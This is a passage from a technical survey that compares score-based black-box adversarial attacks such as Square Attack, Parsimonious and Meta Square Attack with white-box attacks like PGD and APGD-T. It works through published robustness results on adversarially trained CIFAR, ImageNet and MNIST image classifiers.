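On the standard classifier, NES appears to need twice BIM's perturbation, with a median of 0.004 against 0.002. These values are published to only three decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3. The difference also matters little in practice, because ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. NES's median is about one step, and BIM's is about half a step, which such a file can't store.

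ADP, JPEG and RSE are exceptions to this pattern. Score-based attacks needed smaller perturbations than BIM on ADP and JPEG, while on RSE, whose outputs are random, NES needed perturbations about 16 times as large. On these defences, the ratio of perturbation sizes reflects how the defence interferes with each attack more than the value of having gradients.

All of these ratios depend on which white-box attack is the baseline. DeepFool, which is designed to find the smallest perturbation, had a median of 0.040 on PGD-AT, a third larger than BIM's. Compared with DeepFool, SPSA would look almost as strong, with a median of 0.042, and NATTACK would look stronger. An attack designed to minimise distance doesn't always find smaller perturbations than a fixed-ε attack with a search over ε.

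BIM is a fairly weak attack to compare against. At 8/255, APGD-T lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier by 2.8 points more than 20-step PGD did. On PGD-AT, the NES and SPSA curves fall by about 4 points for each extra 1/255 between 8/255 and their median perturbation sizes. If the white-box curve has a similar slope, a stronger attack would reach 50% at an ε about 10% smaller, and NATTACK's ratio would rise from 1.0 to about 1.1.

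Dong and colleagues also found that defence rankings can change with ε. Against white-box attacks, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 and lower accuracy at 0.15. Scionis and colleagues found similar shifts when they moved ε away from the RobustBench values. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The accuracy curves of two attacks can also cross or spread apart as ε changes, so the ratio of their perturbation sizes at 50% accuracy may not hold at 10%.

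### Square Attack and later measurements

Square Attack is not among the 15 attacks, but its fixed-ε results allow a rough estimate. On the Mądry classifier at 8/255, it leaves robust accuracy 6.06 points higher than 20-step PGD does and 8.82 points higher than APGD-T does. With the same slope of 4 points per 1/255, Square Attack would need an ε of about 9.5/255 to match PGD at 8/255 and about 10.2/255 to match APGD-T, a perturbation roughly 20% to 30% larger. The estimate assumes that Square Attack's curve falls as steeply as those of NES and SPSA, and Croce and Hein gave the attack only 5,000 queries.

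Like PGD, Square Attack works inside a fixed ball and doesn't shrink a perturbation once it succeeds. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe Square Attack as having low success rates when the ball is small, and propose a score-based attack that reduces the ℓ2 distance instead. The attacker estimates a gradient from the scores of slightly altered copies of the image and follows it until the classifier's answer changes, which gives a point on the decision boundary. The attacker then estimates the gradient again at that point and searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original image.

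The semicircle comes from plane geometry. If the boundary were a straight line, the boundary point nearest the original image would form a right angle with that image and the current point, so it would lie on the circle whose diameter joins them. Real boundaries curve, so the attacker repeats the procedure. The method can also pursue the harder goal of pushing the true class out of the classifier's top K answers.

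*AttackBench* (2024), the main recent effort to measure attack distances, covers only gradient-based attacks and leaves gradient-free ones, including score-based attacks, to future work. It scores an attack by how close its whole curve of success rate against perturbation size comes to the best curve obtained by combining all the tested attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same scoring to choose reliable attacks for robustness tests.

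Adding score-based attacks would require choosing a query budget for them. AttackBench counts each forward and each backward pass as a query, and Scionis and colleagues, who build on it, allow an attack at most 1,000 queries. That is enough for 500 steps of PGD but only five steps of NES with the settings Dong and colleagues used.

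## How large is the gap on adversarially trained classifiers?

Even strong white-box attacks fail on some images when a classifier is adversarially trained, so success rates at a fixed ε can separate the attacks again. On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, Square Attack leaves robust accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than APGD-T does. The gap is two to four times as wide on some classifiers with very high clean accuracy. However, two papers report score-based attacks that beat PGD on adversarially trained networks.

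### The AutoAttack test

The broadest comparison comes from Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack, which covered 49 deterministic classifiers, meaning those that always give the same scores for the same image. Of these, 43 were trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. Croce and Hein used the original networks where available and retrained the others with the released code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 validation images.

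Every classifier faced the same four attacks with the same settings:

- APGD-CE, one run of 100 iterations;
- APGD-T, 100 iterations for each of nine target classes;
- FAB-T, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also with 100 iterations for each of nine targets;
- Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries.

Square Attack doesn't lack computing power here, since even APGD-T's 900 steps cost only about as much as 2,700 queries.

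Croce and Hein may have slightly weakened Square Attack by running it for 5,000 queries with a shrinking schedule designed for 10,000. As a result, the square halves in area six times instead of eight. On a CIFAR image, it shrinks from 29 pixels wide to 4, whereas the full schedule would shrink it to 2.

In a separate experiment on the same classifiers, Croce and Hein ran PGD with fixed step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts. The tables below include the results for a step size of ε/4, so they show the gap to ordinary PGD as well as to APGD-T.

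### Ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR

The table covers thirteen CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with fairly modest variations on adversarial training. Each row gives the first author of the classifier's paper and the main change, except for TRADES, which appears under its own name. PGD uses cross-entropy loss, and ε is 8/255 except for TRADES, which Croce and Hein tested at 0.031. Accuracies are percentages.

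| Classifier | Clean | PGD | APGD-T | Square Attack | Gap to PGD | Gap to APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon: extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69 | 61.86 | 59.54 | 66.63 | 4.77 | 7.09 |
| Alayrac: extra unlabelled pictures | 86.46 | 60.72 | 56.27 | 66.37 | 5.65 | 10.10 |
| Hendrycks: pre-training | 87.11 | 57.13 | 54.94 | 61.99 | 4.86 | 7.05 |
| Rice: early stopping | 85.34 | 56.82 | 53.43 | 61.37 | 4.55 | 7.94 |
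| TRADES: loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92 | 55.24 | 53.10 | 59.43 | 4.19 | 6.33 |
| Qin: penalty on local curvature | 86.28 | 55.48 | 52.85 | 60.01 | 4.53 | 7.16 |
| Engstrom: public code library | 87.03 | 51.90 | 49.32 | 58.12 | 6.22 | 8.80 |
| Kumari: attacks on inner layers | 87.80 | 51.75 | 49.15 | 58.20 | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| Mao: metric learning | 86.21 | 49.59 | 47.44 | 56.98 | 7.39 | 9.54 |
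| Zhang: cheaper gradient steps | 87.20 | 46.08 | 44.85 | 55.08 | 9.00 | 10.23 |
| Mądry: the original method | 87.14 | 44.83 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 8.27 | 8.82 |
| Wong: single-step training | 83.34 | 45.93 | 43.22 | 53.32 | 7.39 | 10.10 |
| Shafahi: reused gradients | 86.11 | 45.60 | 41.64 | 51.95 | 6.35 | 10.31 |

Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks PGD and APGD-T on all thirteen classifiers. On average, it leaves robust accuracy 6.1 points higher than PGD does and 8.7 points higher than APGD-T does. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each accuracy is about half a point, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. Square Attack also left a higher robust accuracy than originally reported for every classifier, so relying on it alone would have overestimated robustness by more than the original evaluations did.

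The gap to APGD-T tends to grow as the classifiers get less robust, from 6 or 7 points near the top of the table to about 10 near the bottom. To see why, let s be the number of pictures that Square Attack breaks divided by the number that APGD-T breaks. With c for clean accuracy and r_W for robust accuracy under APGD-T,

robust-accuracy gap = (1 − s)(c − r_W).

On twelve of the thirteen classifiers, s is between 75% and 80%, so Square Attack breaks roughly three quarters as many images as APGD-T whether the classifier is fairly robust or not. The gap in percentage points is wider on the weaker classifiers because APGD-T breaks more images there. On Alayrac's classifier s is only 67%, because APGD-T's targets make it unusually effective. The untargeted version with the same loss and five restarts left 62.03% of images correctly classified, almost 6 points more than APGD-T.

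Five other CIFAR-10 classifiers in the test have gaps of 6.2 to 9.8 points relative to APGD-T. Two of these were trained with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples, and one was tested at ε = 4/255. Seven more classifiers either mask their gradients or have almost no robustness to APGD-T, with gaps from −12 to +89 points.

The gap in points is smaller on CIFAR-100.

| CIFAR-100 classifier | Clean | PGD | APGD-T | Square Attack | Gap to PGD | Gap to APGD-T |
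|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | 59.23 | 32.91 | 28.48 | 34.26 | 1.35 | 5.78 |
| Rice | 53.83 | 20.57 | 18.98 | 23.57 | 3.00 | 4.59 |

Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy. Hendrycks' two classifiers share an architecture and a training method, and their gaps to APGD-T in robust accuracy are 7.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.78 on CIFAR-100. Measured as success rates, the gaps are 8.1 and 9.8 points, so the CIFAR-100 gap becomes the larger one. Rice's CIFAR-100 classifier is a much smaller network than Rice's CIFAR-10 classifier, and its gap is slightly smaller on both measures.

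### High clean accuracy and wide gaps

Some variants of adversarial training produce classifiers that are more accurate on clean images, around 90% or above, but much less robust than they appear. Square Attack fails to reveal most of this weakness. The next table adds a second version of PGD that has the same steps and restarts but uses the CW loss, which is the negative of the margin.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss | APGD-T | Square Attack | Gap to PGD, CW loss | Gap to APGD-T |
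|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding: a separate ε for each picture | 84.36 | 50.36 | 51.44 | 41.74 | 55.53 | 4.09 | 13.79 |
| Zhang and Wang: feature scattering | 89.98 | 66.79 | 55.30 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 3.82 | 21.83 |
| Kim and Wang: "sensible" adversarial learning | 91.51 | 58.24 | 55.90 | 35.93 | 61.30 | 5.40 | 25.37 |
| Zhang and Xu: adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.42 | 66.61 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 0.27 | 29.34 |
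| Wang and Zhang: bilateral training, model 1 | 92.80 | 60.61 | 58.42 | 33.61 | 64.22 | 5.80 | 30.61 |
| Wang and Zhang: bilateral training, model 2 | 92.82 | 69.10 | 65.86 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 0.91 | 37.04 |

On the last classifier, Square Attack leaves 66.77% robust accuracy and APGD-T leaves 29.73%, a gap of 37 points. The larger number of breakable images explains only part of this gap. Square Attack broke 41% as many images as APGD-T, whereas it typically breaks 77% as many on the ordinary classifiers. At 77%, the gap would have been about 15 points.

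Square Attack does better than cross-entropy PGD on three of the six adversarially trained classifiers, and it is never more than 6 points behind PGD with the CW loss. Square Attack and PGD with the CW loss both optimize the margin, but only PGD uses gradients. The gap between these two attacks is 4.5 to 8 points on the thirteen ordinary classifiers.

So the extra width does not come from access to gradients alone. It comes from what APGD-T does with them, which the last classifier in the table shows step by step:

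- PGD with the CW loss leaves 65.86% robust accuracy.
- Switching to the DLR loss lowers this to 49.01%.
- Letting APGD choose the step size lowers it to 36.58%.
- Aiming at nine target classes in turn lowers it to 29.73%.

A score-based attack could use the same loss and targets, because both need only the scores. Running Square Attack on the DLR loss, or against nine targets in turn, would show how much of the 37 points it could recover. Without that experiment, these wide gaps are best read as the difference between two particular attacks, not as the effect of losing the gradient.

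### Two results in which score-based attacks beat PGD

Moon and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 8/255, using 1,000 randomly chosen images that it initially classified correctly. Their Parsimonious attack succeeded on 48.0% of the images, compared with 47.2% for PGD with a step size of 2/255. This seems to contradict the AutoAttack results, especially since the classifier came from the same public contest as the Mądry classifier in the tables above.

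Converting all the results for the Mądry classifier to success rates puts them on one scale.

| Attack | Effort per picture | Pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | up to 5,000 queries | whole test set | 39.1% |
| PGD, original contest result | 20 steps | whole test set | 46.0% |
| PGD, run by Moon and colleagues | 20 steps | 1,000 | 47.2% |
| Parsimonious | up to 20,000 queries | 1,000 | 48.0% |
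| PGD, run by Croce and Hein | 100 steps, 5 restarts | whole test set | 48.6% |
| APGD-T | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | whole test set | 49.2% |

The weak PGD baseline is enough to explain Parsimonious's lead of eight images in 1,000. Croce and Hein's PGD used the same step size (ε/4 = 2/255), but its extra steps and restarts put it slightly ahead of Parsimonious. APGD-T's success rate is 3.2 points higher than that of the contest's 20-step PGD. Adding that difference to the 47.2% that PGD reached on Moon and colleagues' sample gives about 50%, which would put Parsimonious a little over 2 points behind APGD-T. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the deficit could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

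That still leaves Parsimonious 9 points ahead of Square Attack, which had a quarter of the queries. Moon and colleagues report that Parsimonious took 1,261 queries on average over its successes, with a median of 356. At most about 23% of those successes can have taken over 5,000 queries, or the average would be higher. Parsimonious must therefore have broken between 37% and 48% of the images within 5,000 queries. Square Attack's 39.1% lies inside that range, so the larger budget could account for nearly all of the difference between the two attacks or for none of it.

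Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) found a wider lead over PGD in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. They introduced DFO-CMA, which draws candidate perturbations from a Gaussian distribution and reshapes it around those that raise the loss most. They write the perturbation as ε·tanh(τ) and search over τ, which can take any value, so every candidate stays inside the ball.

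They trained a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 on PGD examples and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images at ε = 8/256, with up to 20,000 queries per image. For attacks that use tiles, the table gives the best result over the tile sizes they tried.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 42.0% | 1,130 |
| DFO-CMA | 40.2% | 1,676 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 1/256 | 36.0% | – |
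| Bandits | 34.8% | 1,993 |
| DFO with a simplified, diagonal CMA | 34.7% | 1,379 |
| DFO with single random steps, the (1+1) strategy | 31.7% | 1,865 |

Only two of the five score-based attacks beat PGD, and DFO-CMA did so only with fine tiles. With 10 tiles along each side of the image, its success rate fell to 30.4%, below PGD's. Coarse patterns are effective against standard networks, but many seem to have failed against this one.

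PGD was again a weak baseline, probably weaker than in Moon and colleagues' test. With a step of 1/256, moving a pixel value from one edge of the ball to the other takes 16 of the 20 steps, which leaves little room to correct a bad start. PGD's 20 steps also took about as much compute as 60 forward passes, while the score-based attacks could use more than 300 times as many passes.

The AutoAttack results suggest how much a stronger attack would add. On eleven of the thirteen ordinary classifiers, APGD-T's success rate was 3 to 5 points higher than the rate implied by the original paper's robust accuracy. For the other two, the original papers had already used very strong attacks. Adding 3 to 5 points to PGD's 36% would remove half or more of Parsimonious's 6-point lead, and might well remove all of DFO-CMA's.

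The larger query budget also matters. By the same reasoning as before, Parsimonious could have broken between 34% and 42% of the images on Meunier and colleagues' network within 5,000 queries, so it might not have beaten even 20-step PGD at that budget.

The two papers are therefore consistent with the AutoAttack results, but they suggest that score-based attacks can do better than Square Attack does with 5,000 queries. Dong and colleagues' perturbation sizes also suggest this, since NATTACK tied with BIM. Given enough queries, the best score-based attacks roughly match a short run of PGD on these classifiers, and they probably remain a few points behind a strong white-box attack.

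### Newer ImageNet classifiers

*RobustBlack* extends the comparison to much larger networks, including several near the top of the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard. It uses 5,000 validation images at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, and its white-box attack is AutoAttack instead of PGD. The change of attack makes little difference, because APGD-T alone came within 0.1 points of the full ensemble on an adversarially trained ImageNet network in the AutoAttack test.

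The table gives success rates, with the best of ten transfer attacks in the last column. Square Attack is the only purely score-based attack in the study. SignFlip is decision-based, and TREMBA and BASES query the target but start from substitute networks, which had standard training in this test.

| Classifier | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
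| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

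The three residual networks at the top had ordinary adversarial training. The four below them, two convolutional networks and two transformers, also had heavy data augmentation, pre-training and weight averaging. The gap between AutoAttack and Square Attack is 28 to 30 points on the residual networks and 17 to 19 points on the other four. As on CIFAR-10, the gap in points is smaller where the classifier is more robust, but here Square Attack's successes also fall as a share of AutoAttack's, from 41% on ResNet-18 to about a third on the four newest networks.

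This study gave Square Attack only 1,000 queries per image, which exaggerates the gap. With that budget, the attack succeeded on 79% of images against a standard ResNet-50, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 99.7% at the same ε with 10,000 queries. But the small budget only partly explains why the gap is wider than on CIFAR-10. In the AutoAttack test, Square Attack had 5,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 and still succeeded on fewer than half as many images as APGD-T.

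*RobustBlack* suggests that Square Attack struggles against the best defences because their decision boundaries differ from those of the substitute network. But Square Attack doesn't use a substitute, so that can't be the explanation. A shortage of queries and the smaller number of breakable images are more likely causes.

Attacks that use substitutes depend heavily on which ones the attacker has. Quadrupling TREMBA's budget raised its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 3.6% to 5.2%, and BASES did no better with four times the budget. Giving BASES adversarially trained substitutes helped far more, raising its success rate on Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack. However, one of those substitutes was a Swin-B trained by the same group with the same method, which an attacker might not have.

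## How does the gap change with the query budget?

The gap shrinks as a score-based attacker makes more queries, but each extra query closes less of it. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) ran Square Attack at four budgets on 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Robust accuracy was on average 22 percentage points above the AutoAttack value with 500 queries per image, and 6 points above it with 5,000.

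### A fast rise and a long tail

The curve s(q), the share of images an attack breaks within q queries, usually climbs steeply and then flattens. Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted its first 200 queries for untargeted attacks on three standard ImageNet networks, and Square Attack had a higher success rate than the other attacks on all three. The median and average query counts from their ℓ∞ test at ε = 0.05 show how long the curve's tail is. Each cell gives the median, then the average, over successful attacks.

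| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 24, 197 | 11, 73 | 1, 31 |
| DFO, diagonal CMA | 20, 424 | 20, 417 | 2, 211 |
| SignHunter | 95, 471 | 39, 129 | 43, 95 |
| DFO-CMA | 259, 630 | 143, 270 | 107, 219 |
| Bandits | 218, 957 | 136, 727 | 36, 394 |

On Inception v3, half of Square Attack's successes took 24 queries or fewer. The average across all successes was 197, so the slower half must have averaged at least 370. By the same arithmetic, the slower half averaged at least 135 queries on ResNet-50 and 61 on VGG-16-BN.

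Attacks that perform similarly at a small query budget can differ at a larger one. The diagonal version of DFO needed a median of 20 queries on Inception v3, about as few as Square Attack, so the two would have looked almost the same at a budget of 20 queries. But diagonal DFO needed more than twice as many queries on average, and it failed on 2.3% of images, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack.

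In tests by Moon and colleagues, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images against Inception v3 at this ε. Square Attack's success rate was therefore about 50 percentage points lower after 24 queries and a few tenths of a point lower after 10,000.

Targeted attacks start much more slowly. The table shows the share of 1,000 images left correctly classified and not moved to the target class in Yatsura and colleagues' runs on the same three architectures, also at ε = 0.05. It includes Meta Square Attack, their modified version, which the next part explains.

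| Network (clean accuracy) | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (77.3%) | Square Attack | 76.9% | 75.1% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Meta Square Attack | 67.1% | 52.0% | 27.8% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16-BN (75.0%) | Square Attack | 74.5% | 72.2% | 51.5% | 17.4% |
| VGG-16-BN | Meta Square Attack | 62.5% | 45.2% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Inception v3 (77.6%) | Square Attack | 77.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 59.8% |
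| Inception v3 | Meta Square Attack | 74.4% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 49.5% |

In the targeted setting, Square Attack almost never succeeded with 500 queries, while PGD reached every target in Moon and colleagues' test on Inception v3. The gap at 500 queries is therefore nearly as large as the clean accuracy, and on Inception v3 it is still about 60 percentage points at 5,000 queries.

### A learned schedule for Square Attack

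Square Attack's original schedule scales with the budget, so the square shrinks from 18 pixels wide to 1 even in a 500-query run on a CIFAR-10 image. AutoAttack's schedule halves the area at fixed query counts, so the square has only shrunk from 29 pixels wide to 10 after 500 queries.

Neither schedule adapts to the attack's progress. Yatsura and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network, or controller, and added a second to choose the colours. Each controller has two hidden layers of ten units and about 150 adjustable weights. The resulting method, Meta Square Attack, keeps the original's striped start and random positions.

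The width controller takes two inputs after each query t. One is the time, encoded as log₂(t/5,000 + 1), which runs from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries. The other is a running record of recent successes,

R_t = γ R_{t−1} + (1 − γ) r_t / 0.25,

where r_t is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly old results fade. The controller's output s′ then gives the width of the next square,

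s = 1 + σ(s′)(s_max − 1),

rounded down to a whole number of pixels. Here s_max is the largest width allowed and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The colour controller keeps a success record for each of the eight possible colour shifts and uses these records to set the probability of trying each one. Every shift keeps a minimum probability, so the attacker never stops trying any of them.

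To train the controllers, Yatsura and colleagues needed a network whose gradients they could compute, so they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An attacker could do the same with few resources. They then ran 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 test images that they did not use in the later evaluation, making ten passes over them. At each query they computed how a small change in the controllers' weights would change the loss after the next square, and adjusted the weights to raise that loss.

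This training is greedy because it treats the current perturbation as fixed and rewards only the immediate gain in loss, so a square gets no credit for making later squares more effective. Backpropagating through a thousand accept-or-reject decisions would have given much noisier gradients. Square widths and colours are discrete and have no gradient, so the training used smooth approximations to both.

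After training, the attacker needs only scores from the target. When Yatsura and colleagues gave the width controller artificial success records, it shrank the squares over time, as the hand-made schedules do, but more slowly when squares kept succeeding. This makes sense, since frequent successes suggest that coarse changes can still help. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, the colour controller chose black and white shifts about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling.

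The width controller accounts for most of the improvement at small budgets. With 500 queries on a classifier by Gowal and colleagues, learned widths lowered robust accuracy to 76.9%, from 80.0% under the better hand-made schedule, and learned colours added nothing. At 5,000 queries, learned colours mattered more. Using them with the original schedule lowered robust accuracy to 67.2%, the same as using both controllers together.

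### How much of the gap remains

The next table averages the published results over all 16 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives the robust accuracy, followed by its gap to the 52.2% average under AutoAttack.

| Queries per image | Original schedule | AutoAttack's schedule | Meta Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.0%, 21.8 points | 72.9%, 20.6 points | 68.6%, 16.3 points |
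| 1,000 | 68.6%, 16.4 points | 68.7%, 16.4 points | 64.6%, 12.4 points |
| 2,500 | 61.9%, 9.7 points | 63.3%, 11.0 points | 60.3%, 8.1 points |
| 5,000 | 58.6%, 6.3 points | 60.3%, 8.0 points | 58.2%, 6.0 points |

The AutoAttack values come from RobustBench and cover all 10,000 test images, while the Square Attack runs used 1,000. The smaller sample seems representative. On the seven classifiers that also appear in Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack, Square Attack with AutoAttack's schedule left an average accuracy of 58.8% on the sample and 58.6% on the full test set.

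At 500 queries, Meta Square Attack does as well as the original schedule does at 1,000. Its advantage over the better of the two older schedules averages 4.3 points at 500 queries but only 0.4 points at 5,000, where it is slightly worse on one classifier. This may be partly because the controllers were trained on 1,000-query attacks and had to extrapolate to longer ones.

Under the original schedule, raising the budget from 500 to 1,000 queries lowers robust accuracy by 5.5 points, and raising it from 2,500 to 5,000 lowers it by 3.4. If doubling the budget again to 10,000 lowered it by another 3.4 points, a gap of about 3 points would remain. The actual gap would probably be larger, because the gains are shrinking.

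Square Attack's original schedule beats AutoAttack's by 1.7 points at 5,000 queries, so Croce and Hein's results probably understate what the attack can do with that many queries. On the thirteen ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in their test, a better schedule might narrow the average gap to APGD-T from 8.7 points to about 7.

The gap closes more for some classifiers than for others. The results for Meta Square Attack on eight of them are below, with each classifier identified by the first author of its paper, except for TRADES.

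| Classifier | AutoAttack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | Gap at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 62.8% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 4.4 points |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 74.6% | 70.3% | 67.0% | 65.4% | 5.9 points |
| Hendrycks | 54.9% | 70.6% | 66.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 5.5 points |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 66.8% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 58.7% | 5.6 points |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 67.8% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 6.7 points |
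| Zhang: cheaper gradient steps | 44.8% | 66.4% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 51.9% | 7.1 points |
| Wong | 43.2% | 63.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% | 49.8% | 6.6 points |
| Ding | 41.4% | 62.2% | 59.1% | 55.9% | 54.1% | 12.7 points |

Ding's classifier has by far the widest gap at 5,000 queries. The last 2,500 queries lowered its robust accuracy by only 1.8 points, so a larger budget alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Ding's is also one of the classifiers on which ordinary PGD does much worse than APGD-T, which suggests that the choice of loss matters more there than the number of queries.

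On adversarially trained ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255, the gap closes more slowly. Raising the budget tenfold to 5,000 queries lowered robust accuracy under Meta Square Attack from 43.3% to 37.8% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.5% to 45.8% on a ResNet-50. AutoAttack lowered it to 25.0% and 27.6%, leaving gaps of about 13 and 18 points. ImageNet images have about fifty times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, which may be why a few thousand queries close less of the gap. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers, the remaining gap was only about 3 points.

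The size of the starting square also matters on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues' setting of 5% of the image works well on undefended networks, but on the robust ResNet-50 it left accuracy at 59.8% after 500 queries, compared with 54.6% for AutoAttack's setting of 80%. By 5,000 queries the two were within half a point of each other. With a small query budget, a poor starting size can therefore widen the measured gap by several points.

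Yatsura and colleagues claim improvements of up to 20%. Compared with the better hand-made schedule, only the targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks gain 20 points or more, with a maximum of 35 points. The largest gain is 5.6 points on the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, 4.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points on robust ImageNet networks, so these results don't support a 20-point improvement in estimates of robust accuracy for adversarially trained classifiers.

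### A million queries per image on MNIST

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack with a large query budget on two adversarially trained MNIST classifiers at ℓ∞ ε = 0.3. They allowed 20,000 queries per run and 50 random restarts, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded, so an image that resisted every run took a million queries. Croce and Hein ran the attack once, with 5,000 queries.

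| Classifier | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Square Attack, 50 × 20,000 queries | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.56% | 88.25% | 88.13% |
| TRADES | 92.97% | 92.58% | 93.33% |

Both teams took their classifiers from the same two papers. If they attacked the same trained weights, using 200 times as many queries fooled the first classifier on only 31 more of the 10,000 images and the second on only 39 more.

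Square Attack was 0.12 percentage points behind the best earlier results, which came from white-box attacks, on one classifier and 0.75 points ahead on the other. The Mądry classifier had kept 91.47% accuracy under the earlier SignHunter attack.

The extra queries helped little here partly because Square Attack was already close to the best white-box result after 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries don't bring it that close, so this experiment doesn't show that a million would help as little there.

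### BlackboxBench and the ranking of score-based attacks

Most papers on score-based attacks compare a new method with a handful of older ones. *BlackboxBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, puts many attacks into one codebase, where they all follow the same loop of starting, querying, generating a perturbation, and checking whether to accept it. It includes 16 score-based attacks and 988 evaluations of them. The ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one per class, and allow 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

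MCG ranked first among the score-based attacks in both targeted and untargeted tests, and P-RGF was a close second. Both use a surrogate network. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients from queries alone.

On a standard ResNet-50, the success rates of four surrogate-assisted attacks (MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack) rose fastest as the number of queries increased. Almost every method eventually reached a high success rate in the untargeted test, so the ranking mainly reflects how many queries each attack needs.

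Zheng and colleagues also varied ε, with less clear results. At 1/255, MCG and Square Attack had the highest success rate, 31%, and Parsimonious reached 27%. The surrogate seems to have given MCG little or no lead over Square Attack there. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and all the other methods on 100%.

The low success rates at 1/255 are consistent with the gap to PGD being widest below ε = 0.01, but the comparison includes no white-box attack at these perturbation limits.

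Newer architectures take more queries to attack. Zheng and colleagues divided each attack's average query count by its success rate, and for most attacks this ratio was higher on ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In a separate test of four architecture families, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, none withstood white-box attacks. A small query budget therefore leaves a wider gap on these newer networks, even though they are no safer from an attacker with gradients.

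Zheng and colleagues tested defended ImageNet networks with targeted attacks at ε = 0.03 and 100,000 queries. Adversarial training sharply reduced the success rates of most attacks, but the attempts that succeeded took about as many queries as on an undefended ResNet-50. MCG's success rate fell the least, by only 10–15%.

That small loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Zheng and colleagues list one of their two adversarially trained networks as trained at ε = 1/255. The attack limit of 0.03 is more than seven times larger, so that network may offer little resistance to any strong attack at that limit.

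### When the attacker also has a similar network

MCG and P-RGF use a surrogate network as well as the target's scores, so their results don't show how well an attack can do with scores alone. They need a surrogate for the same task as the target and use it on every image, so the benefit depends on how similar the two networks are. Meta Square Attack also needs a network of the attacker's own, but only to train its controllers before the attack, and that network can come from a different dataset.

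Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, show how much such a network can save. In Bayesian optimisation (BO), the statistical model fitted to past queries gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for any untested image x. The attacker next queries the image with the highest value of

μ(x) + β σ(x),

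where β sets how much weight to give to unexplored images.

Before any queries, ordinary Bayesian optimization (BO) predicts the same loss everywhere. P-BO starts from λ times the surrogate's loss, so it only has to learn how the target differs from the surrogate. After each query, the attacker re-estimates λ from the observed scores. If the surrogate predicts poorly, λ falls and P-BO behaves more like ordinary BO.

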